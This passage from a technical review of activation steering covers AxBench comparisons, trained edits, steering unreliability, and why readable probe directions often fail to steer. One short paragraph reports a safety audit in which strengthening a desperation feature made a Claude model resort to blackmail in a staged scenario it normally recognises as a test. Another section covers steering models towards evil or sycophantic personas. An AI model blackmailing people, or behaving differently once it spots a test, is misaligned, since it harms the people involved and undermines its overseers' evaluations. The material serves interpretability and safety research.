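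The main experiment covered five traits, such as formality and politeness. For each trait, researchers computed a steering vector from 50 pairs of contrasting prompts, added a random perpendicular vector of length 1 to it, and compared the original and altered vectors on 100 test prompts. The difference in trait scores averaged 0.12 standard deviations for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, below the usual threshold of 0.2 for a small effect.

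Whether this experiment is informative depends on the length of v, which the paper does not report. If v has length 1, the added vector turns it by 45 degrees. If v has length 10, the added vector turns it by less than 6 degrees, so the experiment compares v with a nearly identical vector.

In an appendix, the added vectors are as long as v itself, and the outputs clearly differ. A vector in the null space would leave the vocabulary scores unchanged, but adding the perpendicular vector changed them 85% to 105% as much as v had in Qwen, and 54% to 84% as much in Llama.

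Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that replacing v with a random vector of the same length moved the scores even further. This is expected from geometry alone. If all vectors have length 1, adding a perpendicular vector to v moves it by 1, while replacing v with an unrelated vector moves it by about √2. If a network responded equally in all directions, the ratio of the first effect to the second would be 1/√2 ≈ 0.71. Qwen's ratios lie between 0.67 and 0.73. Llama's ratios, from 0.47 to 0.68, suggest that perpendicular vectors have somewhat less effect than this, but the ratios are still far from zero.

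The tests are informative only if steering with v has a substantial effect, because two vectors that both do nothing are also equivalent. Venkatesh and Kurapath state that steering works reliably, and they report how far v moves the vocabulary scores from those of the unsteered model. But they do not tabulate its effect on the trait scores, which their main experiment compares. That effect may be small for sentiment in Llama, where a second extraction method gave a vector at 123 degrees to the first, pointing partly in the opposite direction, yet the two produced similar scores. The vectors could be equivalent despite this angle, but the scores would also be similar if neither vector changed the sentiment much. In a further test on familiar prompts, the difference between v and its altered version reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. They attribute this difference to noisy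 classifiers, although the measure already divides by the spread of the scores.

The experiments are therefore weak evidence that large parts of activation space are interchangeable. The toy network and the example from Grant and colleagues are enough to support the more modest conclusion that a successful push does not identify the direction a network uses.

### The case for a lever that is not unique

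An engineer can accept this limitation. If four vectors each raise y by 3, the engineer can use any of them, and having a choice is an advantage. Venkatesh and Kurapath think the limitation affects how the vectors can be interpreted, not whether they work. A movement that Joshi and colleagues call pragmatic interpretability similarly judges methods by measurable results instead of by whether they explain the model.

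This reply is right about tasks that resemble the tests but weaker when conditions change, which is when Joshi and colleagues think a causal account is worth the effort. Vectors that are equivalent on one set of measurements can differ on another. If we add a second output z = 2·h1 to the toy network, all four vectors still raise y by 3, but (5, 1, 0) raises z by 10, (1, 1, 0) raises it by 2, and the other two don't change it.

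Choosing the smallest push does not solve the problem either, because the shortest vector that raises y by 3, (0, ½, ½), gets half its effect through h3. This push is efficient now, but if further training made h3 carry another factor, the push would start to change that factor too. An operator can rely on such a push without knowing what it represents, but has to repeat the tests whenever the model, its inputs or the factors worth protecting change.

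## How well steering works in practice

Most tests of steering use language models, and they usually target a topic, tone or persona. For example, an operator might want every reply to mention the Golden Gate Bridge, or to sound more polite, while still answering the question fluently. How often this works depends heavily on the method and strength of the edit.

### Making the edit

The cheapest method needs only contrasting prompts and an average. The operator collects N pairs of texts, one polite and one blunt, records the activations h⁺ and h⁻ at one layer, and computes

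v = (1/N) Σ (h⁺ − h⁻).

This is the difference of means. With activations of two numbers and two pairs of texts:

| Pair | Polite | Blunt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 2) | (1, 1) | (2, 1) |
| 2 | (5, 1) | (1, 2) | (4, −1) |

The average difference is (3, 0). Adding half of it to a new activation (1, 2) gives (2.5, 2).

A second method sets a feature from a sparse autoencoder to a fixed strength s by adding the change in strength times the feature's direction d. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) do this at every token in *Steering LLMs?*. With s = 100, the edit adds 80d where the feature's strength is 20 and subtracts 30d where it is 130, so the same setting can strengthen or weaken the feature. This method needs no contrasting prompts, but the operator has to find the right feature among many thousands.

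The third method trains the edit. The operator collects replies that show the wanted concept, freezes the model's weights, and adjusts a vector by gradient descent until the model gives those replies a high probability. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, introduced a version called ReFT-r1, which uses one vector w for reading and writing. During training it changes each activation to

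h + m·w,

where m is the average of the k largest values of max(0, w·h) in the text. Afterwards the operator adds αw, as with any other steering vector. The "r1" stands for rank one, because every change lies along a single direction. LoReFT, an older relative, trains an edit that uses a few directions.

### AxBench

Wu and colleagues built AxBench to compare these methods with prompting and fine-tuning on the same tasks. They took 500 concepts per layer from published descriptions of autoencoder features, covering two layers in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 replies that express it, and the Gemma model supplied 72 ordinary replies for contrast.

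In the steering test, the model answers ten everyday instructions per concept, with 14 different strengths for each steering vector. Five of the instructions serve to choose the best strength and the other five to measure the result. A language model then gives each reply 0, 1 or 2 for how well it includes the concept (c), follows the instruction (i) and reads fluently (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

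3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f),

or 0 if any of the three is 0. A reply with scores of 2, 1 and 2 gets 3/(½ + 1 + ½) = 1.5, while a perfect answer that never mentions the concept gets 0.

AxBench also tests how well methods detect a concept in text. A method's score is the probability that it ranks a random text with the concept above a random text without it, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Method | Detection | Steering (0 to 2) |
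|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | – | 0.741 |
| LoRA (a cheap form of fine-tuning) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting clearly performed best, and its lead was wider on the bigger model. Over hundreds of concepts, directions that detected a concept well often steered poorly, as the geometry of Park and colleagues would lead one to expect. A linear probe detected concepts as well as the difference of means did, but steered less than half as well. Choosing autoencoder features with labelled texts greatly improved detection but did not improve steering.

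Autoencoder features score low partly because of how they are labelled. Wu and colleagues concede that the automatic labels tend to describe single tokens rather than abstract ideas. If a feature's label is wrong, steering with that feature will not produce the named concept, even if the feature has a strong and consistent effect.

### Results since AxBench

Jørgensen and Hansen tested this explanation. They matched features of Gemma-2-9B to the tags that users had put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". After filtering out rare tags and features with little direct effect on the output, they kept the 50 best matches per forum. On several forums, these features scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but prompting still did better.

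Jørgensen and Hansen's comparison with LoRA is not like for like, because prompting also scored higher on their labels than on the original ones. This suggests that a tag like "baseball" is an easier target. But on the score for including the concept, the gap between features and prompting mostly closed, so better labels seem to explain much of the earlier failure. Jørgensen and Hansen still describe steering with features as "controlled damage" and recommend it more for research than for products.

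Two papers from May 2026 overturned AxBench's main ranking, at least in some settings. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* describes a vector that edits only the first two and last two tokens of the prompt. The model generates its reply without further edits, but the edited tokens can still influence every later token through attention. The researchers train the vector's strength and direction together, so nobody has to search for a good strength for each concept.

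Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, started from an observation about prompting. They ran the same reply through a model with and without a steering instruction in the prompt, and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The instruction changed the activations at some tokens strongly and barely touched others, whereas an ordinary steering vector pushes equally everywhere. Their edit therefore reads the strength from each activation:

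h ← h + α·max(0, w·h + b)·z.

Here w sets the size of the push and z sets its direction. For example, let w = (1, 0), b = −1, z = (0, 2) and α = 1. An activation of (3, 0) then gets a push of 2z = (0, 4), while an activation of (1, 0) gets no push. The best version edits every layer and is trained to make the edited activations match those that the prompt produces.

| Model (layer from which the concepts came) | Prompting | Difference of means | Four-token vector | Token-specific edit |
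|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B (10) | 0.698 | 0.297 | 0.803 | – |
| Gemma-2-2B (20) | 0.731 | 0.178 | – | 0.871 |
| Gemma-2-9B (20) | 1.075 | 0.322 | 0.905 | 1.120 |
| Qwen2.5-32B (32) | 1.060 | – | 1.102 | – |

Trained edits can therefore beat prompting on this benchmark, though the margin is small on the larger models and the Qwen result covers only 100 concepts. The token-specific edit is also trained to imitate the effects of prompting, so it requires a prompt that produces the desired behaviour.

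Heyman and Vandeputte found a similar result when they steered three models towards evil, sycophantic and hallucinating personas. They compared methods at the level of coherence that prompting achieved. A difference of means at one layer scored 29 to 35 out of 100 for the trait, prompting scored 72 to 96, and the token-specific edit scored 84 to 96.

On formatting instructions, such as writing a stated number of sections, the best edit beat prompting on two of four models but did much worse on Gemma-2-9B, with 72% accuracy against 86% for prompting. One direction per instruction seems to be too little for some of these tasks, since it cannot specify how many sections to write. Combining prompting with a single-layer edit worked best. It raised accuracy on all four models, from 62–86% with prompting alone to 83–93%, with some loss of coherence.

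Steering can also be useful for a model that already follows prompts, because users' instructions can override a prompt more easily. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* found that when users told the model to avoid the target concept, prompting was the least robust method and vectors that act on every token were the most robust.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

AxBench reports averages, which can hide many failures. If a vector raises the score of the wanted answer by 3 on 60% of inputs and lowers it by 2 on the other 40%, its average effect is still +1.

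Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) were the first to measure how well steering works on a large scale, in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They tested Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions about traits such as sycophancy and short-sightedness. They computed each steering vector from the difference between the model's activations at the wanted and unwanted answer letters. For each question, they applied the vector at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, subtracted the unwanted answer's score from the wanted answer's at each strength, and fitted a line to these differences against strength. A negative slope means that steering had the opposite of the intended effect.

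The slopes varied widely within every set, and in several sets almost half of them were negative. This was partly due to the format, because the vector worked better on some sets when the wanted answer was "B" and on others when it was "A", even though the training data balanced the two letters. Vectors usually carried over to new system prompts and user prompts, but less well when the new prompt changed the model's unsteered behaviour. This is a problem because people mostly want steering for behaviour that a model does not already show.

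Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a thesis posted online in February 2026, found a way to predict which vectors will be unreliable. Braun used 36 of the same sets with Llama-2-7B-Chat. About a third of the test questions moved the wrong way, with a range of 3% to 50% between sets. The predictor is the average cosine similarity between the vector and the individual differences that went into it,

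cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a||b|),

which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.

In the politeness example, the differences (2, 1) and (4, −1) have cosines of 0.89 and 0.97 with their average, (3, 0). The differences (3, 4) and (3, −4) have the same average, but their cosines with it are only 0.6. An operator can't tell the two cases apart from the final vector alone. Across the 36 sets, those whose differences agreed more closely tended to have larger effects and fewer questions that moved the wrong way. Vectors also worked better when the wanted and unwanted activations overlapped less along the vector.

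This check takes little compute because it uses only the activations that already went into the vector. Raising the agreement does not necessarily make steering more reliable. Braun also built vectors from six other kinds of prompt. Those with an explicit instruction or worked examples gave much more consistent differences, perhaps because every pair contained the same added text, but the resulting vectors steered no better on average. Vectors for the same trait built from different kinds of prompt had cosine similarities as low as 0.07, yet they still tended to succeed and fail on the same sets. Braun concludes that the difficulty lies in the behaviours themselves, some of which no single direction represents well. The thesis covers one model from 2023, and its test questions are answered with a single letter or word rather than a long reply.

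### Features that look alike

Researchers usually describe a learned feature by the texts that activate it most and the tokens it directly makes more likely. *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior* (Goel, Kauvar and Turner, Anthropic, May 2026) showed that two features can match on both and still have completely different effects when used for steering.

Researchers asked a Claude model for the colour of grass in one word. Two features in the middle layers were active on the prompt. Both responded to the word "green", mostly in computer code, and both promoted tokens related to green. Suppressing the first left the answer as "Green", while suppressing the second changed it to "Red".

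The two features influence different later features. The first mainly connects to features for hexadecimal colour codes, such as the digits in "#6dbe5b". The second connects to features for naming colours in many languages, including one that makes the model say "green". The first feature should therefore matter when the model gives a hex code. When the team asked for the hex value of green and suppressed this feature, the answer changed from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue.

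The researchers find the connections by calculating how strongly each feature feeds into each later one through the model's weights, and scoring pairs higher if they are often active together. Otherwise, the list could include connections that rarely matter on real text.

They then collected ten groups of three to five similar features. In each group, suppressing only one of the features changed the model's answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the candidates from descriptions, and the team scored the position r of the right feature among n candidates as

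(r − 1) / (n − 1).

First place gives 0, last place gives 1, and random ordering gives 0.5 on average.

| Information about each feature | Normalised rank |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it | 0.457 |
| Texts and promoted tokens | 0.446 |
| Texts and downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Opus did little better than chance when given only example texts. The downstream features helped more than the promoted tokens, but even with all the information, the right feature often did not rank first. Ten groups is a small sample, and Anthropic presents the work as preliminary.

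The same method helped in a safety audit. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally recognises a staged blackmail scenario as a test and refuses to take part. Of several features related to desperation, one was connected to features about acting on desperation, while the others were connected to features about discussing it. Only the first made Haiku resort to blackmail when strengthened.

### Strength, layer and lost abilities

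Steering too weakly has little effect, and steering too strongly degrades the model's output, so *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) looks for a theory to replace trial and error in choosing the strength. Part of the damage occurs because transformers rescale the residual stream before each layer uses it, so adding a large vector shrinks everything else. For example, adding (3, 0) to (0, 4) gives (3, 4), which has length 5. Rescaling that to the original length of 4 gives (2.4, 3.2). The second entry shrinks by a fifth, even though the added vector was perpendicular to the original.

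In AxBench, stronger steering lowered the instruction-following score for every method. The score for including the concept kept rising with strength in later layers, but in earlier layers it rose and then fell, presumably because the text became too poor to express anything.

Steering settings that work at one layer can fail two layers later. In a test on a two-billion-parameter model, *Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports that the same coefficients had about 2.5 times as strong an effect at layer 24 as at layer 22, because the activation vectors were much longer there. The text became incoherent as a result. Tan and colleagues tried all layers and found that the best one hardly depended on the trait being steered. For Llama, which has 32 layers, it was layer 13.

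*Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026) describes a model steered to write calm or stormy prose to match the weather in Joseph Conrad's *Typhoon*. The researchers tried eight steering strengths, from 5% to 50% of the typical length of an activation, at each of 28 layers. Strong steering in the middle layers changed the style most but also reduced coherence most. Steering from calm to stormy prose was easy, and steering back to calm was harder.

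Personas show a different asymmetry. In *Steering at the Source*, a 2026 study of style modulation heads, the coherence of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B collapsed sooner and more steeply when the models were steered towards an extreme character than towards neutral answers. A standard instruction-following test did not detect the early stages of the collapse, so an operator relying on it would set the steering strength too high.

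A steered model can also lose other abilities while still writing fluently. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* tested steered models on short versions of two standard benchmarks, one of school mathematics and one of general knowledge. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The paper trained its vectors with two objectives, and the table includes only the one that steered better.

| | Gemma-2-9B, maths | Gemma-2-9B, knowledge | Qwen2.5-32B, maths | Qwen2.5-32B, knowledge |
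|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 93.0 | 74.0 | 97.0 | 74.0 |
| Prompting | 88.6 | 62.1 | 93.4 | 63.8 |
| Four-token vector | 66.8 | 56.2 | 79.2 | 59.2 |
| Vector on every token | 4.2 | 41.3 | 6.9 | 39.2 |

A model inevitably does somewhat worse at maths when it has to work an unrelated topic into the solution, as the results for prompting show. But applying a vector to every token disturbs each step of the calculation, and this nearly eliminated the ability to do arithmetic. The four-token vector did far less damage, but it still lowered Gemma's maths score by 26 percentage points, compared with 4 for a prompt. That difference matters more to most users than a small advantage on AxBench.

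### Choosing the edit from the current reading

Activation capping and the smallest-push controller edit the activations only when a reading leaves its target range, while steering with a fixed vector edits them regardless of the reading. Several other methods from 2026 also adapt the size or direction of the edit to the current activation.

*Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) treats the layers as successive time steps of a control system. At each layer, the controller compares the reading with a target and scales its push to the remaining error. If the target is 5 and earlier pushes have raised the reading from 3 to 4.5, only 0.5 is left to correct. The controller's settings depend on how a push at one layer affects the next. The researchers found that the derivatives that describe this effect stay similar across the activations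 a layer normally receives, so they can calculate the settings in advance.

The best direction can also vary. *Curveball Steering* (2026) reports that the best vector differs between regions of activation space, and uses a curved path whose length and direction depend on the starting point. The curved path did worse than a straight path on a few behaviours. *IDEEA* (2026) groups the activations for a concept into clusters, computes a direction for each, and applies the direction for the cluster nearest the current activation. If Braun is right that some behaviours have no single direction, methods like these should help most where the individual activation differences point in different directions.

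*Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) goes furthest towards letting an operator request a particular value. Its main example is a multiple-choice question about the colour of coconuts, with options labelled X, C, P and A. The factor is the position of the correct option, "brown", which comes second. The operator lists the possible answers in order, and the current reading q is the model's probabilities for those answers, rescaled to add up to 1.

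Training then does two things at once. It looks for a small subspace, the carrier, such that replacing its contents with those from another prompt makes the model choose the option in the other prompt's position. It also learns a matrix G that turns a request into an edit inside this subspace. With two possible answers, the edit is

G × [log(q₁*/q₂*) − log(q₁/q₂)],

where q* is the requested reading. Suppose the carrier has one dimension and G is 0.5. To go from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.2, 0.8), the bracket is −1.39 − 1.39 = −2.77, and the edit moves the activation by −1.39 along the carrier. If the reading is already (0.2, 0.8), the edit is zero. A limit based on the size of ordinary swaps between prompts keeps the edit from becoming too large.

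In Gemma-2-2B, 94.8% of requests for a particular position produced the matching answer. The same kind of controller reached 81.7% in a subspace found by distributed alignment search, 83.9% in one made of principal components, and 34.2% in a random one. The subspace from the causal search was thus no easier to control than the one that captured the largest variation in the activations, and the higher rate of 94.8% came from training the carrier and the controller together.

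The method can also target readings that no prompt in the data produces, such as an even split between two answers. For these targets, the total variation distance between the target and actual readings averaged 0.10, compared with 0.44 without an edit.

Steering worked much less well on addition. When Muratore and Mathis asked the model to add two numbers as though there were, or were not, a carry, it complied 63.7% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. They also acknowledge that their tasks have short lists of possible answers. For politeness or a persona, it would be hard to list most of what the model might say.

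## Why a readable factor may resist control

If a probe can read a factor along some direction, it is natural to expect that pushing along that direction will change the model's behaviour. The AxBench results are a warning against this, because linear probes detected concepts about as well as any method but steered worst of all. The expectation rests on four premises:

- The probe reads the factor itself, not something that accompanies it.
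- When the factor changes naturally, activations move along the probe's direction.
- The network's output depends on that direction at the layer where the push happens.
- Later layers do not cancel the push.

A probe can be perfectly accurate even if some of these are false.

### When the probe reads something else

Researchers sometimes train a probe to predict a language model's final answer from an activation partway through its written reasoning. The probe's success doesn't necessarily show that the model has already decided, although researchers may interpret it that way. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) point out in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* that just before a model writes the name of an option, its activation has to carry information about that name, whether or not the option will be the final answer.

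Researchers trained two probes of the same kind on activations from just before Qwen3.5-4B first named a wrong option, when it had not yet mentioned the right one. The probe for the option about to be named was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 23.4% for guessing. The probe for the final answer was right 22.1% of the time, compared with 18.6% for guessing. But an answer probe reached 85.7% one token before the model wrote its answer in the conclusion. Anyone who tested only at that point could think the probe had detected a decision when it had only predicted the next word.

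The order was reversed for Qwen3-8B on general-knowledge questions, where the final answer was much easier to decode than the next option. The two experiments used different models, tasks, probes and positions, so the cause is unknown. A successful answer probe may therefore be decoding either the final answer or the next option, and a push along its direction might change only the next word.

### Weights and patterns

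A probe that reads exactly the right factor can still give the wrong direction for a push. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explained why for classifiers of brain recordings. Suppose one sensor picks up a signal of interest s together with a disturbance d, such as the heartbeat, and another picks up only the disturbance:

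x1 = s + d, x2 = d.

The weights (1, −1) recover s exactly, since x1 − x2 = s. The two weights are equal in size, although x2 contains nothing of s and is needed only to subtract the heartbeat. Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who took large weights as a map of brain function could cut in the wrong place.

Suppose (x1, x2) is an activation and a later layer computes x1 + x2. The smallest push that raises the reading by 1 is (½, −½), which leaves that sum unchanged.

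| Change | Effect on the reading x1 − x2 | Effect on the later sum x1 + x2 |
|---|---|---|
| s rises naturally by 1, adding (1, 0) | +1 | +1 |
| Push by (½, −½) | ½ + ½ = +1 | ½ − ½ = 0 |

The push changes the reading exactly as a real change in s would, but it does not change the sum. If the later layer computed x1 + 2·x2 instead, the push would change the result by ½ − 1 = −½, which is opposite to the intended direction.

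Haufe and colleagues call the weights a filter, and the direction in which the data move with the factor a pattern. For a single reading w·x, the pattern is

a = Cov(x) w / Var(w·x),

where Cov(x) is the covariance matrix of the data. If s has variance 1 and d is independent with variance 4, this matrix has rows (5, 4) and (4, 4). Multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (1, 0), and the reading has variance 1, so the pattern is (1, 0). Pushing along it raises both the reading and the sum by 1. Filter and pattern point the same way for every choice of w only if the entries of x are uncorrelated and equally variable, which is unlikely in a trained network.

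*Navigating Neural Space* (2022) applies this argument to concept vectors in image classifiers. For a concept that is either present or absent, the pattern is the difference between the average activations in the two cases. This may be why the difference of means steered more than twice as well as a linear probe in AxBench.

A pattern is a better candidate direction for a push than a filter, but it can fail because it includes whatever else changes with the factor in the data. If s and d had a covariance of ½, the pattern would be (1.5, 0.5), and pushing along it would also raise the disturbance. The formula also leaves out the rest of the network, so if the later layer used only x2, a push along (1, 0) would have no effect.

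As with Buurmeijer's controller, a push that changes the probe's reading need not change the model's output. *RAPTOR* (2026) reports that its pushes almost always drove a probe's probability above 0.9999 or below 0.0001, but the researchers still checked the generated text separately.

### Task progress in a robot policy

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, tested several of the premises on one factor in π0.5, the robot model that Buurmeijer and colleagues had steered. The factor is the share of a task's time that remains,

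τ = 1 − t/T,

which falls from 1 at the start of a task to 0 at its end. They distinguish three properties:

- A factor is weakly decodable if a linear probe predicts it well on new data of the kind it was trained on.
- It is strongly decodable if the same probe, without retraining, still gives the right value after someone changes an input that the factor depends on. For example, a probe for the height of the object named in the instruction should switch from the mug to the bowl when the instruction does.
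- It is steerable if setting the reading to the value for a changed input makes the model act as it would on that input.

To test for steerability, the researchers apply the smallest push that moves the probe's reading to the value for the changed input, much as Buurmeijer's controller does. The steerability risk is the average distance between the resulting actions and the model's actions on the changed input. A low risk means the factor is steerable. Such a push can fail in the same way as the push (½, −½).

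The team used a version of π0.5 trained further on ten simulated tasks, such as putting a named fruit on a plate. A probe at the first layer of its language-model part predicted progress with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. They then changed the noun in the instruction, for example from "pear" to "apple", and kept the camera images the same. The probe's predictions hardly changed, so it was probably relying on the images rather than the instruction.

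Bhardwaj and colleagues trained another probe at layer 10, adding examples with swapped nouns, all labelled as no progress (τ = 1). This probe did respond to the instruction, and its reading stayed near 1 after a swap. But its R² on ordinary runs was only 0.33. They count this as strong decodability, although their definition rules out retraining. Because every swapped example had the same label, the probe may have learned to detect a mismatch between the instruction and the scene.

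The noun in the instruction had little effect on the robot's behaviour. When the instruction named a different fruit, the robot still reached for the original one in all ten test episodes. When the researchers instead moved the named fruit, the robot grasped it in only 3 of 18 episodes and otherwise reached for its old location. The robot was therefore probably still making progress on the original task after the noun was swapped, and the probe that was insensitive to the instruction may have described its behaviour better than the retrained one.

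The team used the first-layer probe to move progress forward by a fifth of the task. Separate probes at the 17 later layers detected no change. The robot's actions also stayed far from the later actions in the demonstration, which they would have come to resemble had the steering worked. The researchers conclude that progress is not steerable, but they call the result narrow because they tried only one direction, one layer and one steering strength, on five demonstrations.

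The direction also came from the probe that ignored the instruction, at a layer where the team could not train a probe that responded to the instruction. Probes that responded to it began to work only around layers 5 and 6. Nobody has yet tried to steer with the layer-10 probe. π0.5 does respond to some pushes of this kind, since Buurmeijer and colleagues used one to change where the robot gripped an object. Progress may be harder to change because the camera images still show an unfinished task after the push.

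The probe was still useful for detecting disturbed runs. When blur, noise or an obstacle disturbed the images, predicted progress stalled, and the researchers flagged runs in which it fell behind schedule. This method ranked a disturbed run above a normal one 96% of the time, compared with 89% for the best detector trained on other kinds of disturbance. On new tasks, it did so 85% of the time, compared with 92% for that detector.

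### Steering Pythia during training

*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) examined when in training a readable direction starts to affect the output. The study used six Pythia models, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points between training steps 1,000 and 143,000. In four families of tasks, its probes predicted a label tied to the format of the expected answer.

From step 1,000 onwards, the probes in every model ranked a random positive example above a random negative one at least 99% of the time. The models' own outputs took much longer to reflect the label. The largest model's answer scores ranked such pairs correctly 52% of the time at step 1,000 and reached 91% only at the end of training.

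Xun then added a vector of length 1 along the probe's direction and measured how much the right answer's score rose relative to its best competitor. Xun compared the result with those for random directions of the same length, and counted an effect if it was at least two standard deviations from the random average. There was no such effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training step. Of the other five effects, one was positive, in the largest model at step 8,000, but it had disappeared by step 16,000. The other four were negative, meaning that adding the vector made the right answer less likely.

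If the 48 results were independent, chance alone would produce about one positive effect of this size, so it could explain the single success. Chance is a less likely explanation for the four negative effects, which all occurred within the first 2,000 steps. Those steps cover only 12 combinations, where chance would produce about 0.3 negative effects. The sum x1 + 2·x2 shows how a direction that reads a factor correctly can push the output the wrong way.

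However, the probes probably did not detect something the models had computed. At step 1,000 the probes were nearly perfect, while the largest model's output was close to chance. Heap and colleagues found that networks with random weights preserve much information about their input, so if the prompt's wording reveals the label, even a barely trained network would carry it. Xun reports no comparison with a predictor based on the text alone or with an untrained network. If a probe only detects information in the prompt, there is little reason to expect that pushing the activations along its direction will change the answer.

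The push may also have been too weak to show whether the probe's direction matters. It was not small compared with the activation's usual component along that direction, which in the largest model was 0.038 at step 1,000 and 2.16 at the end. But random pushes of the same length typically changed the score difference by only 0.004 in the smallest model and 0.033 in the largest, and a change of 0.033 alters the odds between two answers by about 3%. If pushes in hardly any direction have an effect, a lack of effect along the probe's direction could mean either that the direction is useless or that the push was too weak.

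Xun reasonably replies that stronger pushes along the probe's direction also had no effect. Xun also argues that the probe's direction gives the smallest push that changes the reading by a given amount, so if that push fails, the success of a more elaborate method needs a special explanation. This doesn't follow, because the push (½, −½) is also the smallest that produces its change in the reading, yet it leaves the sum x1 + x2 unchanged.

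The study also claims that the models respond less and less to the direction as they train. Its evidence is a ratio, the effect of the push divided by the activation's usual component along the direction, which is about 0.11% for the largest model at the end of training. The effect itself is roughly 0.0023, a fourteenth of the effect of a typical random push. When the effect is this small, changes in the ratio mostly reflect growth in the activation's usual component. Steering also never became reliable, so the results support "readable but not steerable by this method" better than the claim in the paper's subtitle, that representations become readable before they become causal. A smaller replication on two OLMo-2 models gave similar results, but Xun rates it as weak.

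### An intervention that failed its own check

The Pythia study would be more informative if it included an edit known to work at the chosen layer. Han and colleagues planned such a check. They pushed activations at layer 20 of Qwen3.5-4B in the direction that most increased their probe's preference for a different option. The push was 0.4 times as long as the activation. They first applied it where the model was about to state its answer, because a working edit should change the answer there. It changed none of 400 answers. They declared the steering experiment uninterpretable, as their plan required, so it is not evidence for or against the probe's direction.

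They then made a much cruder edit, replacing the whole activation before one option's name with the activation from before another's. The next option the model named changed to match in 70% of cases, compared with 8.6% when the replacement came from a random position. An edit at this layer can therefore have a large effect, even though the push had almost none. But the final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without an edit.

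Han and colleagues treat the swap as exploratory because they devised it after the steering had failed. They also note that its success is largely expected, since an activation just before a word must contain what the later layers need to produce that word. The swap is therefore weak evidence about the model's decisions, but a good check that the editing method works. A similar swap in Pythia would have shown whether any edit at the chosen layer could change the answer.

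### The best separator and the best push

When a developer's system prompt asks for JSON and the user asks for plain text, a model has to follow one of them. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 conflicts of this kind. Llama-3.1-8B followed the system prompt in only 10% of them. A linear probe on its activations predicted which side the model would follow with 97% accuracy, averaged over the two outcomes. Much of this accuracy could come from the prompt alone, since a predictor given only the conflict, the style of the wording and which side had made which request reached 80%. The probe's 17-point gain over this baseline is still substantial, and measuring the baseline makes the study stronger than the Pythia one.

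Three standard ways of fitting a probe gave accuracies between 81% and 97% but very different directions, with average cosine similarities between 0.02 and 0.30 (ignoring sign). The steering test covered four conflicts and included only coherent replies in its count, because the automatic check could also pass incoherent ones. In one setting, the check scored 27.6% of replies as following the system prompt, even though 98.3% of all replies were repetition loops.

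| Direction at layer 12 | Coherent replies that follow the system prompt |
|---|---|
| No steering | 13.2% |
| Direction that best separates the outcomes | 15.6% |
| Probe for a single conflict, strength 5 | 11% to 26% |
| Average of the four probes, strength 5 | 39.5% |
| Average of the four probes, strength 7 | 53.0% |

The direction that best separated the outcomes had almost no useful effect and caused refusals and repetition. It is the difference between the two average activations, multiplied by the inverse of the covariance matrix within each outcome, which makes it a filter in Haufe's sense. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, two classes have averages of (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), which differ only in the first entry. Because the noise in the two entries is correlated, multiplying by the inverse gives (1, 2) as the best direction for separating the classes. Most of a push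 along (1, 2) changes the second entry, whose average is the same in both classes.

Averaging the probes may have worked because each one combines a shared direction with details of its own conflict. Suppose the shared part and each private part have length 1 and are all perpendicular to one another. A single probe has a cosine of 0.71 with the shared part, while the average of four has a cosine of 0.89, because averaging keeps the shared part at length 1 but shrinks the combined private part to 0.5.

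This explanation is untested, and the steering experiment did not include the plain difference of means, the direction Haufe's argument supports. The researchers also tested the average on the same four conflicts that its probes came from. Steering hardly changed the replies in two of the eight settings (a setting is a conflict with a given assignment of the two requests). The results show that accuracy is a bad way to choose a steering direction, but not that the average would work on a new conflict.

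### A correctness direction that did steer

Probe directions do sometimes steer a model's behavior. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to distinguish correct from incorrect answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They added the probe's direction at every token while Qwen2-7B answered 617 questions not used in training. The error rate was 56% without steering, 61% at the strongest negative setting and 52% at the strongest positive setting, a full swing of 9.1 percentage points. A random direction changed the error rate by −0.8 points, and a direction perpendicular to the probe's changed it by −0.3. Five other models gave similar results, and the swings across all six ranged from 2.8 to 10 points.

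One reason may be that the filter and the pattern are unusually close here. Cho and colleagues found that, in a subspace of two to eight dimensions, a simple rule detected errors about as well as a trained probe. The rule assigns an activation to the nearer of the two class averages. Correcting for covariance did not help, so the probe's direction is probably close to the difference between those averages. Their probe was also trained with a penalty on large weights, which tends to pull its direction towards that difference.

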